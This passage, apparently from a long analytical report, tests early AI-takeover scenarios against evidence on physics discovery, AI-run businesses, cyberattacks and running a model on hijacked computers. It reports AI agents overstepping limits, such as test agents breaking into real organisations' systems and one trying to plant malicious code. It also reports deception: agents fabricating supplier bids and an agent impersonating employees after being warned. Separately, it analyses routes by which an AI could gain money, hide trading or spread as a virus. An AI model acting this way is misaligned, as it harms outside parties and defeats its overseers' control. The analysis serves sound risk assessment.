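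In 2023 the computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote a detailed rebuttal. titotal took the claim to mean that the AI would rank Newton's theory near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one picture of an apple and one of grass. titotal granted that the first images would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. For example, if the apple turned slightly between frames, markings would vanish at one edge and appear at the other, and the AI could infer a solid, three-dimensional object. But the gains would soon shrink. Once the AI was confident that the apple was accelerating steadily, the 2,001st frame would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

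Newton's theory would be hard to reach because it holds that all masses attract one another, and apples on a webcam show no sign of doing so. The force between two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Each apple would accelerate at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared and move about a nanometre in ten seconds, roughly the width of ten atoms. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too low, but this does not affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

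The AI would also have simpler explanations than Newton's, such as that the ground exerts a constant force on everything or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A webcam also couldn't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity's strength changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

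Evidence that favors Einstein over Newton is even harder to get. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives two classic examples. Mercury's orbit shifts about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate predicts. Astronomers needed telescopes for both measurements, and an eclipse for the second. titotal also revealed that the two pictures in the post were computer graphics, made with software that included neither theory of gravity.

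These arguments refute the claim as titotal read it. Yudkowsky's wording was weaker. It only requires the AI to consider general relativity as a hypothesis, which is easy for a mind that can consider billions of them. titotal's spaceship even supports Yudkowsky's claim a little. One of Einstein's starting points was that a person in a closed, accelerating room in space would feel just what a person standing on Earth feels, so an AI that took the spaceship seriously would already have one of Einstein's ideas. However, an engineer can't use a theory on a list of billions until evidence favors it over the others, and three frames would not provide that evidence.

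A real AI would not face this test, because it could read a physics textbook. titotal acknowledged that no actual system would be anywhere near so constrained. The dispute matters more for knowledge that no textbook contains, such as how to build a kind of machine nobody has built.

### Models trained on orbits

Researchers can test on real models whether learning to predict well leads to the laws behind the predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict where each planet would go next almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen.

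Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics. They gave it a little extra training on 1 percent of the true values for the forces acting on the planets in our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's answers. Five samples of its answers produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

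They also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the correct force for ten of them, and had to supply the remaining forces without being told what the numbers were. Most of the results were poor, although the training data of all three models surely covered Newton's law. The test is weak evidence about current AI because it used only five solar systems and the models are now well behind the best.

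Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the main failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model was given.

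When its input included 100 positions, the model in effect fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the input was just two positions, the results reversed, and they could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's mechanics because, over a short interval, the next position depends only on the current and previous ones.

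The ellipse-fitting model predicted more accurately over the long range, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer Newton's law. The researchers got Newton's force by imposing a restriction they knew would suit it. They also had to know what to look for, because the network did not output an equation. In Solomonoff's ideal, the preference for short programs is supposed to select laws like Newton's, but ordinary training on predictions evidently does not do so reliably.

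Programs built to search for laws have done better. BBC Science Focus reports that in 2009 researchers at Cornell University gave an AI data from a swinging pendulum, from which it recovered Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum. Here, too, people had chosen an experiment that would reveal these laws.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test than the apple. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), the test would train an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis tried something similar with an AI limited to early twentieth-century knowledge, and that the AI found neither relativity nor quantum physics.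 This one failure doesn't show that a larger model would also fail.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has given a reason to expect such failures, described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. AI models learn by reducing the gap between their predictions and the data, and Einstein had almost no gap to reduce. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on a hidden planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argued that an AI trained to reduce errors would also have invented the extra planet. If he is right about the history, it partly supports Yudkowsky, because Einstein reached his theory with very little new data. But Einstein did so by choosing unusual assumptions, and a machine that extracted all the information in its observations might still lack that skill.

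### Thinkism and the pace of experiments

Even a correct theory leaves much to be learned by experiment, as Kelly argued on The Technium in the same year as Yudkowsky's story. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that no AI could think over every past experiment on nuclear fission and come up with working nuclear fusion in a day. He expected simulations to help, but thought people would have to check a simulated cell against real cells, which would still grow at their usual speed. In a shorter Technium post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added that some researchers succeed through persistence rather than brilliance, by repeating an experiment until it works.

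*Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly that a blog reposted in 2013, divided his argument into two questions, one of which was how much data a clever mind needs. The reply cited a study in which half of the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. It also pointed out that people had lenses for more than two thousand years before they had good microscopes, so the materials for a discovery can lie unused for a long time. The portrait is a good example of how little data can be enough, but the participants had seen Napoleon before and only had to pick him out from the faces they knew. A small amount of data is much more useful to somebody who already knows a lot about the subject than to somebody new to it.

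The other question was whether experiments can go faster. According to the reply, innovation ran at an estimated three to four times its normal rate during the Second World War, when governments spent heavily and large groups of scientists worked together. An AI could do the same by gathering money and running many copies of itself. This is a fair answer to the view that the pace of research is fixed, but a factor of four is far from a million, and the wartime gains came from more laboratories and people as well as better thinking.

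Faster thinking alone can't shorten a project to less than the time its tests take. If a project takes ten years, five for thinking and five for tests, an infinitely fast thinker would still need five years. To finish in one year, it would also have to cut testing time by 80 percent, by running more tests at once, choosing them better or replacing some with simulations.

In 2025, both sides of a debate on this subject accepted that experiments would be a bottleneck. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project, about their scenario for the coming years. Kokotajlo said some people had once proposed much faster stories, in which an AI emails a laboratory and immediately starts building nanotechnology. In his and Alexander's scenario, superintelligences need a lot of real-world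 experience before they can build new technologies, and they spend about a year getting it by directing existing companies and factories.

Kokotajlo thought a year could be enough because there would be about a million AIs, they would think 50 to 100 times faster than people, and they would learn more from each experiment. Those speeds are modest by Yudkowsky's standards. At 50 times human speed, an AI could do five months of thinking in three days.

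Patel doubted that a year would be enough. He argued that inventors have often succeeded by tinkering before anybody had a theory, as when the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought inventions depend on progress elsewhere in the economy. If curing cancer requires a computer model of a whole cell, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have needed decades to improve computer chips. When Kokotajlo asked how long superintelligences would need to build a robot economy that could keep going without people, Patel guessed about ten years.

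Alexander replied that an AI could look for the route to a goal with the fewest obstacles. He suggested that if engineers now rely half on simulation and half on testing, AIs might move to 90 percent simulation and 10 percent testing. He also conceded that AI was then much less efficient than people at learning from data, and he gave their timetable only about a 20 percent chance. The two sides' timetables differed by a factor of ten, whereas Kelly and the believers in an overnight transformation had disagreed about whether it could happen at all. The difference between one year and ten matters to anyone hoping to notice a takeover in time, but either would give people far longer than three days.

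### Discoveries from existing data

Patel also asked why models that had read so much had not combined known facts into new discoveries, as a researcher once did by connecting magnesium deficiency with migraine. By late 2026 there were some examples. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how the historian Mark Humphries used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the artist of an unsigned 1808 sketchbook. The drawings followed a common route from Montreal to Fort William, so the route alone couldn't identify the artist. The model named a French aristocrat and found a reference to his travel journal in a 2014 dissertation, which nobody had connected with the sketchbook. Humphries confirmed the match by comparing the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey.

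AI has gone much further in mathematics, which also doesn't require waiting for experiments. IO+ reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. Software checked each proof.

Physics is harder to settle this way. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page approach to quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. He had developed it with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra, and other physicists disagreed about its merits. A few days earlier, a theoretical physicist had explained in Science 2.0 that a new theory of this kind would not be enough, because physicists already have several mathematically sophisticated candidates but no experiment that could distinguish between them. An AI that produced a hundred more theories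 would be in the same position as the webcam AI with its long list of possible laws.

Checking an AI's work can also take longer than producing it. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes an experiment in which a researcher had ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models finished a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

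Some experiments are already getting faster, however. At Yale University, Logan Wright designs experiments in which machines control every input and output, so that an AI can run them through language and code alone. In one, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Claude adjusts laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and records the results. It can do a week of human work in a night. But an atom responds to a laser pulse almost at once, and an experiment on an ageing cell would still take months or years.

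## Getting money without a body

Laboratory work costs money, and so do the computing power, equipment and hired help that the early scenarios relied on. Most of the fictional AIs therefore look for money early. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the AI raises funds through legal or illegal economic activity, without specifying how. Alexander and Tegmark described specific ways to get rich. Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents real businesses to run, so there are now results to compare with the stories.

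### From starting funds to purchases

To buy things, an AI needs starting funds, a way to earn or steal more, an account or wallet to hold the money, and a seller with something useful.

An AI can start earning with very little money. A program that sells translations or computer code has no stock to buy, and its owner already pays for the computer it runs on. An AI that has left its owner's computers loses that subsidy and, unless it steals computing power, has to pay for it from the first day.

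The AI can earn money only from customers who don't know or don't care that the seller is a program, and it can steal money only by exploiting a security flaw or deceiving a victim.

An AI would have trouble holding money in a bank, because the law in most countries requires banks to check their customers' identities. It could hold cryptocurrency instead, since any program can generate the cryptographic keys that make up a wallet without giving a name. But landlords, laboratories and most equipment suppliers want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars usually check identities too.

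Some purchases are much easier than others for an AI without a body. Renting computing power often requires only a valid card, while buying laboratory equipment requires a delivery address and someone to unpack it.

### Nakamoto's forum post

In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander used Bitcoin to show how little an AI would need to make a fortune. He pointed out that Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor, had posted its design on a cryptography forum after securing a large personal supply. People adopted the design, and Nakamoto became a multibillionaire with no resources except the ability to write one post. Nakamoto wasn't superintelligent, so Alexander proposed the case as a lower bound on how dangerous a superintelligent programmer with internet access could be.

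This leaves out a lot of work and waiting. Nakamoto also wrote the first Bitcoin software and spent about two years improving it with volunteers. In May 2010, nineteen months after the design appeared, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. At that price, the million or so coins that analysts usually attribute to Nakamoto would have bought about 200 pizzas. Even in 2016, when Alexander was writing, a bitcoin cost less than $1,000, so the coins were worth less than $1 billion and became a multibillion-dollar fortune only later.

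Alexander had also picked one success from many attempts. Several cryptographers proposed digital currencies before Bitcoin without getting rich, and most of the thousands that came after it have failed. An achievement sets a lower bound on ability only if an equally able agent could repeat it, and nobody knows whether Nakamoto could have. Suppose a design of the same quality has one chance in a thousand of catching on. An AI could release a thousand designs, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But the designs would compete for the same buyers, who have limited money and patience and would have to choose to adopt a new currency.

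Nakamoto appears never to have spent the fortune, apart from a few small early payments. Anyone can watch the coins on Bitcoin's public ledger, and a large sale would probably lower the price and prompt investigators to look for the seller. Nakamoto has kept enormous wealth for more than fifteen years without being identified or giving a bank a name, but the case is weaker evidence about earning or using money.

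### Doubling money in Tegmark's story

In the opening story of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*, a team called the Omegas launches an AI named Prometheus on a Friday morning. By nightfall it is ready to earn money on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online jobs such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half of the job types acceptably well. It writes a simple program for each of these, and the team runs the programs on rented Amazon computers, earning more than $2 for every dollar of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the proceeds on more computing.

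The Omegas' money therefore doubles every eight hours. Ten doublings multiply a sum by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so $1,000 becomes $1,024,000 in 80 hours. An investor earning 9 percent a year, Tegmark's example of a pleasing ordinary return, needs about eight years for one doubling and 80 years for ten.

This growth can't last, because the number of recordings to transcribe is limited. The Omegas start to exhaust the supply of jobs and find that they can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. They reach that level when they put in about $333,000 a round, since they run three rounds a day and each one doubles the money put in. Without a limit, their stake would have exceeded the world economy's annual output within ten more days.

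Even $1 million a day may be too high. In the story, tens of thousands of people compete for these jobs. If there were 50,000 workers, $1 million a day would come to $20 a day each, and people who lost that much income would probably complain.

The Omegas next consider computer games. They think a game made with $1 million of computing could bring in $250 million in a week, but they reject the idea because games need full access to customers' computers, and Prometheus might use that access to escape. They choose animated series instead and charge 49 cents for most episodes. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. The table shows how growth slows as the business gets larger. It uses the $1 million a day from online jobs as the media company's starting point.

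| Period | Daily income | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| First weekend, online jobs | Up to $1 million | 8 hours |
| First month of the media company | From $1 million to $10 million | About 9 days |
| Next two months | From $10 million to $100 million | About 18 days |

Making $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode means selling about 200 million episodes daily. If revenue doubled a few more times, most of the people on Earth would have to watch.

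People also do much of the work in Tegmark's story. In the months before the launch, the Omegas create thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts in false names and set up shell companies. They buy advertising and recruit staff themselves because they don't trust Prometheus with those jobs. The story is about how fast an AI might earn once people had given it funds and accounts. An AI acting alone would have to arrange all this itself, although it would have no reason to stay out of the games market, as the Omegas do.

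### Whether people would close the markets

The Omegas also reject the stock market, partly because new regulations introduced after a crash have limited their options. Three years earlier, readers in the *Superintelligence 8* thread had argued about the more drastic step of closing the markets to stop an AI from dominating them.

One commenter replied that an AI could do great damage even if it only ever learned to buy and sell, because owning a very large share of the world's assets would let it disrupt the economy. It could also hire people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. The commenter conceded that the AI would have to be much better than its competitors. Another participant thought the AI might earn some billions of dollars by trading, but would have to buy and run companies to grow further.

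Governments have less drastic options than closing every exchange, such as suspending trading in a share or freezing an account. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake. Large orders also push prices up before the buyer has finished buying.

It takes about ten doublings to turn $1 million into $1 billion, and another ten to reach $1 trillion. Hedge funds have made billions without anybody closing the markets, so an AI trading through one might not cause alarm during the first ten doublings, but it would be very hard to hide during the next ten.

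### What AI agents have earned

In late 2024, Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco, launched Vending-Bench, which tests AI agents by having them run a simulated vending machine business. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, an article on the French site Developpez, every model failed at first. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime in progress.

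In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon's staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Its biggest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

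Six months later, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reported better results. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled the number of refunds.

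The shopkeeper also remained easy to fool. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, with $1,000 to start. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

The current simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, bargains by email and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs. That is 31 times the starting money, or almost five doublings in a year, while the Omegas manage five in 40 hours. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about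 $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

Some of the profits in the simulation came from dishonest bargaining. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An AI trying to gain power would have no obvious reason to be more honest.

By late 2025, the leading models could also run a real vending machine profitably, according to the Developpez article. The sums are small, however. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* reports total sales of a little over $14,000 from seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies.

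Businesses with rent and wages to pay have done worse. In San Francisco, Andon gave an agent a shop with three employees, $100,000 and a debit card. After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, nearly half the loss. The agent also approved every request for time off, which sometimes left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

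Andon's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in two weeks. By the time Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* appeared, the café had sold just over $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of more than $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up. The Israeli news site Ynet later reported that Mona had spent about $38,000 in its first months and taken in $9,000. Andon then replaced the model behind the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which began to cut back on orders.

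Trading needs no premises or staff. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks with $10,000 of real money. Two made a profit and four lost money. This is weak evidence of skill, because if six traders were guessing and each had an even chance of a profit, at least two would finish ahead about 89 percent of the time.

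### Money that an AI controls

In these business experiments, the money belonged to Anthropic or Andon, which could close the business at any time. The Project Vend agent could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. The agent in the San Francisco shop could spend with its debit card, but Andon's researchers reviewed its messages to employees. An AI fully controls money only if it can spend without permission and nobody can take the money back.

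Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey set up to post on the social network X, shows how easily people can confuse attracting money with controlling it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. An unknown person then launched a joke cryptocurrency inspired by its posts and sent it some of the coins. The chatbot promoted the currency, and its wallet was soon worth more than $1 million on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet, however, so the chatbot only appeared to have repeated Nakamoto's success on a smaller scale.

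Identity checks are one reason agents still depend on people. Swedish businesses rely on BankID, a digital identity system that Mona could not use. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, the agent looked for suppliers that didn't ask for BankID. It signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the company did not require it, and arranged internet service by email. Andon's staff had to step in when Mona needed to register the business and file tax returns.

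Mona also emailed officials in an Andon employee's name while applying for an alcohol licence, reasoning that they would take a real person more seriously. After a warning, it promised to stop but then used another colleague's name. Identity checks blocked some transactions and made others more expensive, but the agent could still pass as a person in an ordinary email.

A willing owner can remove most of these obstacles. In September 2026 Andon launched Pion, a platform that gives other people's AI agents access to email, telephones, web browsers and banking to run real companies. Andon said it wanted the public and policymakers to know how well AIs can acquire resources on their own, and described automated monitoring as its highest priority. Anthropic had warned in its first Project Vend report that criminals could use such agents to finance their activities, and that more capable AIs might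 have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. Until somebody checked the accounts, an agent whose owner never looked at them would have much of the freedom that Bostrom's AI must obtain for itself.

The agent would still have to pay for its computing. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In November 2026, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026). A run of the vending simulation produces 60 to 100 million output tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million, these would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the $500 the agent starts with.

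Tegmark's team earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing. If an AI reinvests everything and each round multiplies its money by *r*, after ten rounds it has *r*¹⁰ times what it began with. Starting from $1,000, it would end with about $1 million if *r* is 2, about $1,630 if *r* is 1.05, and about $600 if *r* is 0.95.

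## Taking over computers and networks

An AI that ran on stolen computing power would avoid that bill. Hacking could also bring it money and control of physical equipment, and the early scenarios include all three uses. Stealing money is the easiest of the three, since one badly protected company can yield a fortune. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. To run on other people's computers, an AI would have to take over many of them and keep control of them.

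### Alexander's virus and Bostrom's hijacked machines

The boldest version is in Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*. AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, had an internet connection, and Alexander asked why the first superintelligence should not have one too. Such an AI might write a virus that infects every computer in the world. The virus would fill each computer's empty memory with a partial copy of the AI, and the partial copies would join over the network to form full ones. The AI would then control every computer, including those that target nuclear weapons, so it could force people to bargain and demand enough resources to build its own industrial base. Alexander wrote that people would then be in the same position against the AI as lions are against humans.

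This plan needs no new science and no accomplice, because the AI gets its factories by threatening their owners. But it reveals the AI early, while the AI still depends on power stations run by people.

Hacking played a smaller part in Bostrom's scenario than in Alexander's, where the AI had no other plan. Bostrom's AI could hire or persuade people instead of hijacking robots and automated laboratories. He listed trends that could help such an AI, including cloud computing, web-connected sensors, drones, automated factories and electronic payments. He wrote that an AI could seize such assets "at digital speeds", though better cybersecurity might make this harder. He doubted that any of these trends would matter much, since the AI could probably manage with a single accomplice.

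Alexander's plan assumes that the AI finds flaws in nearly every kind of computer before defenders do, that a mind can run split across slow, scattered machines, that an attacker can reach weapons through the internet, and that people do not disconnect their computers in large numbers.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

No known virus has come close to infecting every computer. WannaCry, which spread around the world within a day in May 2017, hit a few hundred thousand machines. In 2024, Western agencies exposed a network of 260,000 hijacked devices run by a company with links to China, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK after record online attacks*. If there are about two billion personal computers in use, that is roughly one hijacked device for every 8,000 computers. Computers also run many different systems, so a universal virus would need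 to exploit many separate flaws, all still unpatched on the same day.

AI has made such flaws much easier to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

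Tests on real software and hardware show a similar improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges the company rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges rated "elite", the top category.

Alexander's AI needs more than skill, however, because it has to find flaws that nobody else finds, and defenders can use good models too. The NCSC's Project DROMOS uses leading AI models to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In October 2026, AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, and governments and companies then hurried to update their systems (Boston 25 News, *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*).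 A lead in hacking ability may not last long, although a few months would be enough for an AI in a fast takeoff. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. The people who maintain a program have to check each report, write a fix and persuade users to install it. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes, and said those owners were already in a race with attackers. Haigh advised organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

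Attackers can also be more careless than defenders. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, who thought that automated defence might struggle to keep up because defenders cannot risk breaking the systems they protect. A defender's agent that crashed a hospital's server would cause the harm it was there to prevent, whereas an attacker may not care about the crash. Haste can break systems even without agents. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* blames rushed updates for a series of outages that affected banks and US air traffic control.

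The assumption about flaws is therefore more plausible in 2026 than it was in 2016, provided the AI is trying to break into many computers rather than all of them.

### Who directed the attacks of 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published advice on a new kind of tool that uses AI agents to probe networks for weaknesses. Security professionals use these tools to test their own defences, but criminals and spies have adopted them too. The attacks mostly exploit basic mistakes, such as default passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one company had found 8,105 computers running the tools. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC warned that attackers could now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

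The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, the best-known of the tools. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about AI-assisted campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

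People ran these campaigns. ARTEX turns an operator's instructions into tasks for its agents, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026), and Mynet's *FBI'dan yapay zeka uyarısı geldi* also reports that humans still direct the tools. The incidents closest to the early scenarios happened during safety tests in July 2026, when models attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. The table compares these incidents with the campaigns run by people. It draws on iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) for the criminals and spies, and on the testers' own accounts for the test incidents: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident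 Report* (2026).

| Case | Who directed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through the backup service ConnectWise | A group that Microsoft considers China-aligned | Attempts against more than 2,250 customers, at least 162 of them successful |
| South Korean banks | A Chinese-speaking attacker | Exposure of about 67,000 people's data |
| Attacks on more than 90 organizations | A South Korean gang; police arrested seven suspects | Theft of about 8.2 million records |
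| Vapor Panda campaign | A Chinese espionage group | More than 200 targets, at least nine successful break-ins |
| OpenAI's tests | People set the task; the models went beyond it | Break-ins at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests | People set the task; the models mistook real systems for part of it | Unauthorized access to three organizations |
| AISI's tests | People set the task; the models went beyond it | 19 actions against outsiders, with no harm found |

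The testers' mistakes contributed to these incidents. Anthropic's models were told that their exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company found six such runs among the 141,006 it searched. At AISI, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. Agents took 19 actions outside their task across 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

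The agents were trying to finish an exercise, and none of the three reports describes a plan to gain lasting power. But an AI with an ordinary goal could do much of what the early scenarios described. The AISI activity went on for up to three days before the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI later found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of unauthorized attack more often than earlier OpenAI models.

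One campaign, though directed by people, came close to the self-funding AI of the scenarios. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents stealing access keys for commercial AI models, and The Vanguard USA reports that the agents used the stolen keys to get the computing they needed to look for more. The thieves could therefore use a large AI without running one themselves. But the model stayed on the hardware of its owner, who could cancel a key at any time.

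Attackers still needed human labour to turn access into money. TechRadar describes an American company that offered to pay its attackers, who replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

### Running a large model on ordinary computers

Alexander's virus requires the AI to run on the computers it infects. Leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but one trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) is a reasonable figure for a rough calculation. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, is about that size. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

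A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1,400 GB of fast memory, so it can hold the whole 1,000 GB model. A home computer with 16 GB of memory might have 8 GB free. The virus would therefore have to divide the model among at least 125 home computers, each of which would do its share of the calculation and pass the result to the next.

| | One server with eight AI chips | 125 home computers |
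|---|---|---|
| Memory available | About 1,400 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Data each chip or computer can send per second | About 900 GB | About 0.005 GB |
| Delay in passing on a result | Millionths of a second | About 0.05 seconds |
| Time to produce one token | About 0.02 seconds | About 6 seconds |

The home figures assume an upload speed of 40 megabits per second. The links between the server's chips are 180,000 times faster, but the delay matters more here. Each token has to pass through all 125 computers in turn, which takes 6.25 seconds at 0.05 seconds per computer. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour and three quarters, compared with 20 seconds on the server. Since a token is about three quarters of an English word, the scattered AI would produce about seven words a minute, some 20 times slower than a person speaks, whereas Yudkowsky had defended the idea of a mind that thinks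 a million times faster than people.

Home computers are also unreliable. If each one is on 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 125 will be on only 0.9¹²⁵ of the time, or about two seconds in a million. Storing every piece on four computers would make all the pieces available about 99 percent of the time, but one AI would then need 500 computers. Real computers are less independent, because people in the same country tend to switch them off at night.

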